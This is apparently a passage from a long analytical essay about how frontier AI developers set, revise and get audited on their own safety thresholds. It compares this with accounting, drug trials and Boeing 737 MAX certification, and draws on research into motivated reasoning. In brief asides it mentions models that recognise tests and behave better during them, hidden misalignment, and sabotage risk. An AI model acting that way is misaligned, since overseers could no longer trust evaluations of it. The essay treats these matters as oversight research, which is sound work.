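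At the same time, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the old rules. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the margin. Anthropic plausibly argued that rushing had made the tests worse, and it disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But after breaking the rules, Anthropic itself judged that the breaches posed minimal risk and then relaxed the rules, and nobody outside the company had to agree to either decision.

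### The threshold changes of 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research in its policy. It said that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on them alone. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, including that threshold.

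The rewritten threshold was AI that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it meant capabilities, which is a harder threshold to reach because doubling the amount of research work doesn't necessarily double the progress in capabilities.

In July it settled another ambiguity. Anthropic illustrates progress as growth in computing power multiplied by growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If each grows threefold in a normal year, the total is

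3 × 3 = 9

and doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a total of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose, as an invented example, that chips run short, so that without AI tools the next year would bring only a threefold gain. AI tools bring the gain back up to nine. Compared with the year that would have happened without them, the tools have doubled the pace, because 9 is two threefold years in one. Compared with a normal year, nothing has changed.

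Under the July wording, a company in this position has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue as it is, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

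The reasoning is respectable, but the timing is awkward because the new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. The change may not have affected the verdict, since Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. But Anthropic decided what counts as crossing the threshold when it already had the models and much of the evidence about them.

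The policy changes section of Anthropic's August report also covers the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic revised in May "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May the test has been whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A model that made a team of ordinary biologists much faster, without replacing a leading specialist, might have met the 2025 wording but not the new one. thezvi thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

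The other changes in the August list strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in another. Anthropic now discloses each redaction in the public version of a report, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any outside reviewers. But the fully unredacted report now goes to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic justifies this by citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

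OpenAI has revised its rules too. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked four dangers, including a model's power to persuade people. A model rated "high" on any of them after safeguards could not go on sale. OpenAI had rated several models, including o1, "medium" for persuasion, one step below that limit. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. The revision also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change publicly.

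Anthropic had a similar worry about competitors when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. It also says this situation "has not yet arisen".

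thezvi expects any leading developer to modify its threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even if it technically stays below the line. He accepts that some relaxation is legitimate, since rules that nobody could ever relax would have to be lax from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release is pending.

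Accounting rules also change, but a separate board changes them for every company at once, and a company that dislikes the revenue rule must still apply it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

### Rules that refer back to the developer

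The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting about a thousand participants. Its safety chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, assess at least four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

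The code addresses the question of acceptable risk more directly than the other documents. A company must define measurable tiers of risk, say which tiers it would accept, and justify the choice. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and finds nobody qualified. Because each company defines its own tiers, two companies could set different limits and both follow the code, provided the AI Office accepted their reasons.

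SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition specifies the size of the harm but sets no limit on its probability. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely in its own policy and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

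SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable by replacing the embarrassment of ignoring its framework with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer about to miss its own threshold could therefore comply by changing the threshold and explaining why.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, from a bank to a frontier developer. It requires a written AI policy, clear responsibilities, regular risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. An independent certifier checks that the organisation has these and uses them. The organisation must also set criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the standard lets it choose what they are. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has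 a process for managing risk, but only weak evidence that the risk is low.

### The White House Accord

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord says that companies that train frontier models should have controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee it all. The two-page Accord creates no legal duties, although it allows that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

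The agreement originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced some after meeting the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must have "minimum internal standards" for its controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have its board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

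Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to decide on the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. Each company also writes its own standards, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices. That arrangement would resemble American auditing before 2002, when the accountants' own association wrote the auditing rules.

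The Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the major risks, and customers might still read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the assessors' work.

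Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as *Fortune* disclosed alongside the article. Stricter rules on who may assess would probably bring Schellman business and keep out competitors without accreditation. But readers can easily check her objection against the two-page Accord, and Andersen's consulting work for Enron shows why the objection matters.

Even if the signatories adopted everything Desai proposes, they would have better assessors, but those assessors would still have no agreed level of acceptable risk to apply.

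### The four marks applied

The table applies the four marks of a useful external standard to the five kinds of rule.

| Rule | Written by outsiders? | Fixed before the results? | Would assessors agree? | Consequences for failing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | No | Partly; the developer can revise them | Often not, near a threshold | None of their own, apart from reputation |
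| EU code of practice | Procedure yes, acceptable risk no | Yes for procedure; the developer can revise its tiers | More on procedure than on risk | Fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Procedure yes, acceptable risk no | Yes for procedure; the developer can revise its thresholds | On whether a framework exists, but less on whether a vague one was followed | Up to $1 million per violation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedure yes, acceptable risk no | Yes for procedure | Mostly, on procedure | Loss of the certificate |
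| White House Accord | Broad outline only | Not yet; minimum standards due January 31, 2027 | Unlikely, with no common criteria | None in law |

People outside the AI companies have written a good deal about procedure. Inspectors could check whether a company published a framework, sent its report to the AI Office or held an internal audit, and they would usually agree. But no outsider has specified how much risk is acceptable.

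Timing is a problem mainly because developers can revise their thresholds. When a drug company changes its primary outcome after a trial, the old one stays in a public register, where someone like Turner can find it. Similarly, Anthropic keeps its old policies online and logs each change, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish material changes. Publishing a change makes it visible, but it doesn't make the developer apply the old wording to the model being assessed.

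Agreement between assessors is the weakest point, even for the most precise threshold available. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August judgement using a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Accountants disagree by $107 over a machine sold with two years of support, whereas here two capable assessors could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

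The AI Act now allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted, it let the European Commission start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. A regulator can most confidently fine a company for breaching a clear duty, such as failing to file a report. It would have a harder time proving that a company chose the wrong level of acceptable risk.

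Premise 2 is therefore right that no outside standard sets how much risk is acceptable, but too strong if it means that frontier AI has no outside rules at all. Aviation regulators do set such a standard, expecting a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure because they can measure how often parts fail and calculate what happens when several fail together. No comparable method exists for estimating the chance that a model will secretly sabotage its developer's research, so nobody could apply a similar limit to that risk.

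### Evidence first or standards first

People disagree about whether to build the standard or the measurements first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verifying AI companies is premature because their claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody can say with confidence how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

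Cotra first wants much more evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators who work like scientists, forming and testing hypotheses. They should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and tell tough investigators from friendly ones. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, which they struggle to do now because private sharing between companies is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help write the eventual standards.

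Brundage and colleagues argued in January that audits should start now. They don't think publication is enough, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor could examine those details under a nondisclosure agreement. The auditors they propose would check companies' claims and compare their practices with the companies' own policies, the law and industry best practice. Where necessary, auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The standards would improve as auditors learned from real outcomes.

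Both sides concede a lot. Cotra regards verification and auditing as valuable roles for outside groups, and she expects that controlling the risk permanently will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. She also admits that full openness is impossible. She holds up as an example METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, but METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code, and readers still have to trust that the investigators aren't lying. Brundage and colleagues concede that standards for outside assessment are only beginning to form, that the most thorough audits they propose are not yet feasible, and that auditing could become box-ticking. A conclusion about an AI system may also go out of date within days or weeks.

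The two camps are closer than their argument over order suggests. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, but she works at METR, which does the kind of investigations she recommends. The January paper also lists three METR staff among its many co-authors, though being listed doesn't imply agreement with all of it.

Both have some historical support. American law required audited accounts from 1933, four decades before the Financial Accounting Standards Board existed, and the rules developed while auditors were already working. But early auditors could count the cash and inspect the inventory. In medicine, the method of measurement came first. Researchers were running randomised trials in the 1940s, but Congress did not require drug companies to prove with well-controlled studies that their products worked until 1962.

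The right order probably depends on the claim. Anthropic's weapons filters were off for nearly a year on the platforms its contractors used. An auditor with a list of platforms could have checked whether the filters were running, without any new science. For the claim that unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", an auditor today could examine how carefully the company reasoned but would have no accepted way to test the answer. Cotra's case is strong for claims of this second kind, and a verdict of "low" risk depends mostly on them.

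The Accord's signatories will start with auditors. Under its terms, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the evidence.

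## What an expertise monopoly is, and how far AI developers have one

The auditors that developers hire under the White House Accord will need a standard, and they will also have to see, understand and test the model. According to premise 3 of the argument about AI developers, the developers have most of the access to frontier models and employ many of the people with the skill to assess them. To the extent that this is true, the developers have an expertise monopoly.

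An expertise monopoly has four parts: access to the model and its training records, the skill to judge them, the computing power to run tests, and the right to publish the results. A developer can have a monopoly on some of these but not others. A professor can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and publish what she finds. But she probably can't afford to retrain it, and the company that made it may keep the training data secret. A rival developer has the skill and computing power but normally sees only what a paying customer sees. A government institute may test an unreleased model under an agreement that limits what the institute can publish.

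A check can fail because the people doing it lack just one thing they need. The journal reviewers who missed the switched outcomes in antidepressant trials had plenty of skill, but they didn't have the trial plans.

### Experts without rivals

In *Public health and expert failure*, the economist Koppl (2021) defines an expert as anyone paid to give an opinion, which includes baseball umpires as well as surgeons. He treats experts as ordinary people who want things besides the truth, make mistakes, and can be biased by their incentives without noticing.

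Koppl sorts experts by whether they have rivals and whether they decide for other people or only advise them. He expects the most failures when an expert without rivals makes the decision, as when a central bank sets interest rates, and the fewest when competing experts only advise, as consumer magazines do. A developer that assesses its own unreleased model and then decides whether its staff may use it has no rival and makes the decision. Koppl also expects more failures when the subject is complex, because experts must simplify it and may leave out something important.

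Rivals help, in his account, because each expert has to anticipate what the others will tell the client and explain why they are wrong. An expert without rivals can just announce a conclusion. But rivals are useless if they copy one another, and they may all be timid if they depend on the same buyer. In a 2006 rape case against Duke University students, the prosecutor got a private DNA laboratory to withhold results that helped the defence. The laboratory had other customers and could probably have refused, but only the prosecutor could buy an opinion on that evidence, so he was the only client it had to satisfy in that case.

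Koppl's evidence is weaker than his theory. He applies the theory mainly to SAGE, the committee that advised the British government on Covid, and concedes that most examples of its failures are open to dispute. He wants three competing teams inside such a committee, citing a laboratory experiment in which three independent opinions improved the results and further ones added nothing. His best practical case is Houston's crime laboratory, which did notoriously bad work as part of the police department. It improved after 2012, when the city gave it an independent board and it began secretly adding fake cases to its analysts' workload. But neither change introduced a competing laboratory.

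### When the buyer never finds out

Economists call a service a credence good when customers can't judge its quality even after buying it. Darby and Karni (1973) drew attention to such services in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. For example, a driver whose car starts again after a repair can't tell whether it needed the new part. Competition works less well for these services than for restaurants, where customers can taste the food.

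*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways the seller of a credence good can cheat. A mechanic, for example, can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors and their families presumably know which operations to refuse, though they may also be healthier.

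Economists have proposed two main remedies. Under verifiability, the customer can check what the seller did, for example by asking the mechanic for the old part. Under liability, the seller must supply a treatment good enough to solve the problem. In theory, either should be enough under fairly simple conditions.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment with 936 people. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. The cheap one was worthless to a buyer who needed the expensive one. The experiment switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in all 16 combinations. Liability made the market work much better, while verifiability had at best a small effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient,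 because sellers often supplied treatments that were too weak.

This result fits poorly with Koppl's argument, since it suggests that competition alone may do little when buyers can't recognize good work. The experiment doesn't directly test competition among advisers, because its sellers supplied the treatment as well as the diagnosis. But developers also do both jobs, since they diagnose the risk from a model and decide how much to spend on reducing it.

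A verdict of "low" risk is even harder to check than a car repair, because the driver at least knows whether the car starts. Suppose a developer calls a model's risk low, and a year passes without a catastrophe. If the true chance of one was 1 in 1,000, a quiet year had a probability of 99.9%. If the true chance was 1 in 20, it still had a probability of 95%. The quiet year favours the lower figure by a factor of only

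0.999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

so it tells the public almost nothing about whether the developer was right.

Neither remedy transfers well to AI. The experiment made liability perfect by preventing sellers from supplying a treatment that failed, but no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Verifiability would let outsiders confirm which tests a developer ran, but they would still need expertise to judge whether those were the right tests.

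### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks what a layperson who can't follow the technical argument can do when experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: how well each expert answers the other's points, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

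Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. Some claims about AI can be checked this way, such as a forecast of next year's test scores. For claims about rare catastrophes, the track record consists mostly of years in which no catastrophe happened.

Agreement among experts is easy to misread. Take the invented experts with no stake in the answer, whose verdict of "low" multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 9. When a second expert agrees, Goldman multiplies again by

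P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

If the second expert is just as good and fully independent, the second factor is also 9, for a total of 81. If the second always repeats the first, both probabilities are 100%, so the factor is 1 and the total stays at 9. If the second agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, the factor is about 1.6 and the total is about 14. A reader who started out undecided would be about 99% confident with two independent experts, but only about 93% confident with this last pair.

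In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument does not always hold. Someone who is good at judging experts might add some evidence by choosing which one to follow. Even so, ten safety researchers who trained together and use the same tests may provide little more evidence than one or two would.

### Four combinations of standards and expertise

The table gives one example of each combination.

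| | Many capable outsiders | Expertise mostly with the assessed party |
|---|---|---|
| **External standard** | Company audits | Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX |
| **No external standard** | Medicine before controlled trials | Frontier AI |

Early medicine had many experts but no good way to settle who was right. For centuries doctors bled patients with pneumonia. A second doctor could easily examine the same patient, but would usually have recommended more bleeding. These doctors had learned from the same teachers and books, so their agreement was weak evidence that bleeding worked. In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, compared patients whose doctors had bled them early with others whose doctors had waited, and found that bleeding helped far less than his colleagues believed. He didn't need access to confidential records, because thousands of doctors had patients like his.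 Having many experts did not prevent the error, but it meant that many people could have found it.

The 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Aviation has detailed safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets them. The MAX was an update of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes heavy pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high.

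Boeing first designed MCAS for certain turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds. In the process, a fairly mild system became much more aggressive, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team included members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and nobody evaluated it as one complete function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Boeing also left it out of the pilots' manual, according to *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*.

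The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. False sensor readings had set off MCAS in both cases.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, so the agency doesn't need its own expert on every component. This works only if those employees are free to object and the agency knows which questions to keep for itself, and both conditions failed on the MAX. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that a review panel found that too few FAA specialists worked on the plane and that they knew too little about MCAS. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the agency therefore could not properly assess how Boeing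 proposed to certify the system. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

The rules are stricter for systems whose failure would be worse. For MCAS, the severity depended on how fast pilots would react, and guidance assumed they would take about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. Officials who barely knew MCAS existed could not question the four-second assumption. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it is harsher than the international review, but both describe the FAA's oversight of MCAS as poor.

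The standard was also faulty. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The international reviewers agreed that the FAA had followed its rule for updated aircraft, but found that the rule dealt badly with the combined effect of many changes. Some of the agency's guidance was also out of date. So the MAX case involved both faulty rules and concentrated expertise. The people who understood MCAS were the best placed to notice that the rules didn't fit it, and most of them worked for Boeing.

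Concentrated expertise doesn't always end this way. The same certification process had helped American airlines go more than ten years with only one passenger death, and the reviewers took no position on whether the FAA should stop delegating. The monopoly was also partly a result of policy. *Repentance as Rebuke*, a paper on moral injury in safety engineering, argues that deregulation and cutbacks can leave a regulator dependent on the manufacturer's know-how. There were also outsiders capable of assessing Boeing's work, since the international team spent two weeks on its certification documents after the crashes and could identify which rules had failed and where.

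Frontier AI lacks the rules that those reviewers worked from. It has also had no accidents comparable to the crashes, so errors of judgement are easier to miss.

### What outsiders have

Outsiders can test the behaviour of any released model, and some can test models before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The American government also has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Several private groups, including METR and Apollo Research, specialize in testing frontier models.

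Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may let the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access covers everything, including the model's parameters, its training data and the developer's own test results.

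These levels of access support different conclusions. An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model will help with a dangerous task by getting it to do so once. Showing that the model would never help is much harder, because the evaluator can try only a limited number of questions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access because models can recognize tests and behave better during them. A model's answers alone are weak evidence for a claim such as "severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely".

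Developers decide which level of access an outsider gets. The EU code of practice calls for "sufficient" access for independent evaluators, but nobody has settled what that means. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found that evaluators' access before release varies between companies, from none or less than a week to more than 20 working days. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that METR, Apollo and the American government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Anthropic's decision in October to give a METR team access like an employee's is an exception so far.

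Developers have a legitimate reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators copies of their models. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without any safeguards, and each evaluator with a copy is another target for theft. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is refusing access for security or for convenience.

Open-weight models avoid the problem for some research. Anyone with enough hardware can inspect their internals, and the best are only some months behind the best closed models. Academics can use them to develop methods and study how dangerous behaviour arises, but not to check a particular claim about Mythos 5 or Model 2. The lag also matters most for safety decisions, which concern what the newest model can do that older ones couldn't.

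The skills needed to assess AI models are more widely spread than access to them. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting a model that secretly pursues its own aims takes different skills from building a model, and that an outside group can develop those skills by working with several developers. The argument is plausible, though Apollo would benefit if companies accepted it. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may lack the expertise for tests in specialized or classified areas. Most nuclear weapons experts, for example, work for governments.

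The supply of outside experts is still small. About 40% of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2011 went into industry, compared with about 70% in 2022. Developers employ thousands of people and can pay far more than a university or a nonprofit. Good researchers trained by an outside evaluator may soon leave for a company whose models they used to test.

Finding out why a model behaves as it does takes far more computing power than asking it questions. Turner could recalculate the results of antidepressant trials with the FDA's files and an ordinary computer. A researcher who suspects that one batch of training data made a frontier model deceptive would ideally train the model again without it, which costs more than almost anyone outside the industry can spend. Smaller experiments can help, but the developer can always reply that its large model is different.

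Any user of a released model can publish what it did, but reviewers with the best access have the weakest right to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's August review, but KPMG can't veto an inspection report. Even an unused veto can influence what reviewers write if they expect to need the company's permission again.

### Whether developers are one another's rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard for customers, but not in the way Koppl (2018) wants experts to compete. He wants rival experts to be free to give different opinions on the same question, and newcomers to be free to join them. Each developer normally assesses only its own models, so a reader who doubts Anthropic's rating of Model 2 can't check it against one from OpenAI.

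Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to real rivalry in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some safeguards to allow the tests, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worryingly willing to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

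The two companies don't appear to have flattered each other in these results. A company has a commercial reason to find faults in a competitor's product, and the skill and computers to look for them. But each saw only how the other's models behaved, not their training records, and neither judged whether an unreleased model was safe enough to use.

Developers also share some interests. All of them would suffer if the public or lawmakers concluded that frontier models were too dangerous to build, and a company that reviews a competitor harshly can expect a harsh review in return. Deloitte was in a similar position when it reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality control and passed it. Developers also hire from one another and use similar methods, so a test that gives one company misleading results may well do the same for the others. Goldman warns that laypeople find it especially hard to detect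 a bias shared by a whole field.

In his formula, a second developer's agreement might multiply the odds substantially on a concrete question, such as how often a model helps with requests for malware, but the factor is probably closer to 1 on whether the risk of catastrophe is low. An unfavourable verdict from a competitor would be more informative about shared risks, because it would go against the two companies' common interest.

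Adding evaluators would not solve this if the developer still chose among them. The developer would be the only buyer of opinions on its model, as the prosecutor is for the DNA evidence. Koppl's argument supports using several independent teams, chosen by someone other than the developer and free to disagree in public.

Premise 3 is therefore strongest for unreleased models and training records, where developers control nearly all access and often decide what outsiders may publish. It is weaker for skill, because outsiders have some useful skill, though not much, and it hardly applies to the everyday behaviour of released models. Developers could quickly reduce much of the monopoly by granting access, or a law could make them. Outsiders would also need enough skilled people to use that access. The FAA could have demanded Boeing's documents on MCAS, but too few of its staff knew enough to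 ask for them.

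## How loose standards leave room for bias

Premise 4 of the argument about AI developers is that when standards are loose, people with a stake in the answer can lean towards the one that suits them without noticing. Psychologists have studied this kind of bias for decades, mostly in students and other volunteers but sometimes in working auditors. None of the experiments below involved staff at AI companies.

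### People believe what they can justify

People who want something to be true can't simply decide to believe it. Kunda argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find enough support for it. But their wish affects what support they find. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, or come up with a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she has reasons, and doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

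If Kunda is right, a standard limits bias by removing justifications. Under the American rule on revenue, a manager is just as eager to book a sale early, but he has far fewer figures he could defend, even to himself.

Kunda was answering critics who argued in the 1970s that these results could be explained without a motive. For example, a student with good marks has an honest reason to expect more of them. Experimenters can address this objection by randomly giving people a stake in a high or low answer, so that both groups start with the same knowledge on average. To test premise 4 fully, they would also have to vary how loose the standard is. The best-known experiments either assign the stake at random or vary the standard, but not both.

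### Vague words and flattering answers

In a survey cited by Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. That many can't be better than the typical colleague by a single standard, but each could be right by his own. A professor who lectures well may think teaching matters most in the job, while a colleague with many publications thinks research does.

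Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested this explanation in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989) by asking people to compare their abilities with those of their peers. People flattered themselves more on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as "sophisticated", than on more specific traits, such as "punctual". They flattered themselves less when the researchers set the criteria for them.

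That last result helps rule out some other explanations. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* points out that drivers who are simply deluded about their skill should stay overconfident even after someone clarifies what good driving means. People also aren't mainly boasting to impress the researcher, since paying them to be accurate has done little to reduce their claims.

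Looser criteria produce more flattering answers, but not necessarily because people want to flatter themselves. A good lecturer may value teaching because it is the part of the job he knows best. Similarly, staff at an AI company that is good at building filters might sincerely come to see filters as the core of safety and rate their model highly for that reason.

People don't always overrate themselves. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) tested 756 people in a preregistered replication of a 1999 study. They found, as the original study had, that people rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at difficult ones. A team assessing a frontier model might therefore be modest about its own skill, though this wouldn't necessarily make its verdict on the model more cautious.

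In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) distinguishes factors that a judge thinks should count from factors that the judge wants to count but knows shouldn't. He proposes that the improper factors have more influence when the proper ones are "elastic", meaning vague enough to allow a range of readings. Suppose a manager should hire whichever candidate does better on a test, but wants to hire his friend. If the friend scored 70 and a stranger scored 75, he has to hire the stranger or admit to favouritism. If he knows only that the friend would score between 60 and 85, he can settle on 80 and hire the friend with a clear conscience.

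### Two sides reading the same file

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that randomly assigned people a stake. In the best-known experiment, one person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and another played the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same pages. They then predicted how much a Texas judge who had read the same material had awarded.

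The motorcyclists predicted higher awards than the drivers did, although neither side had private information. The gap was smaller when people read the file before learning which side they were on, which suggests that the bias arises while people weigh the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein also conclude that people evaluate information selectively and that the resulting disagreement makes negotiations fail.

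The bias can cost the people who have it money. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes an experiment in which negotiators who failed to agree went into a strike that cost both sides money. The more biased their ideas of a fair outcome, the longer their strikes lasted. Some negotiators may have been acting tough as a tactic, but the cost gave them a reason to stop.

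Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When asked which nearby districts were comparable to their own, both sides tended to choose districts whose salaries supported their position. The study was not an experiment, and the negotiators may have been posturing. But "comparable" is a loose criterion, and a developer faces a similar choice when it picks the baseline for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

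### Auditors told who had hired them

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) report the experiment closest to a safety assessment. They gave 139 auditors at a Big Four firm five problems that American accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as when to book revenue. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

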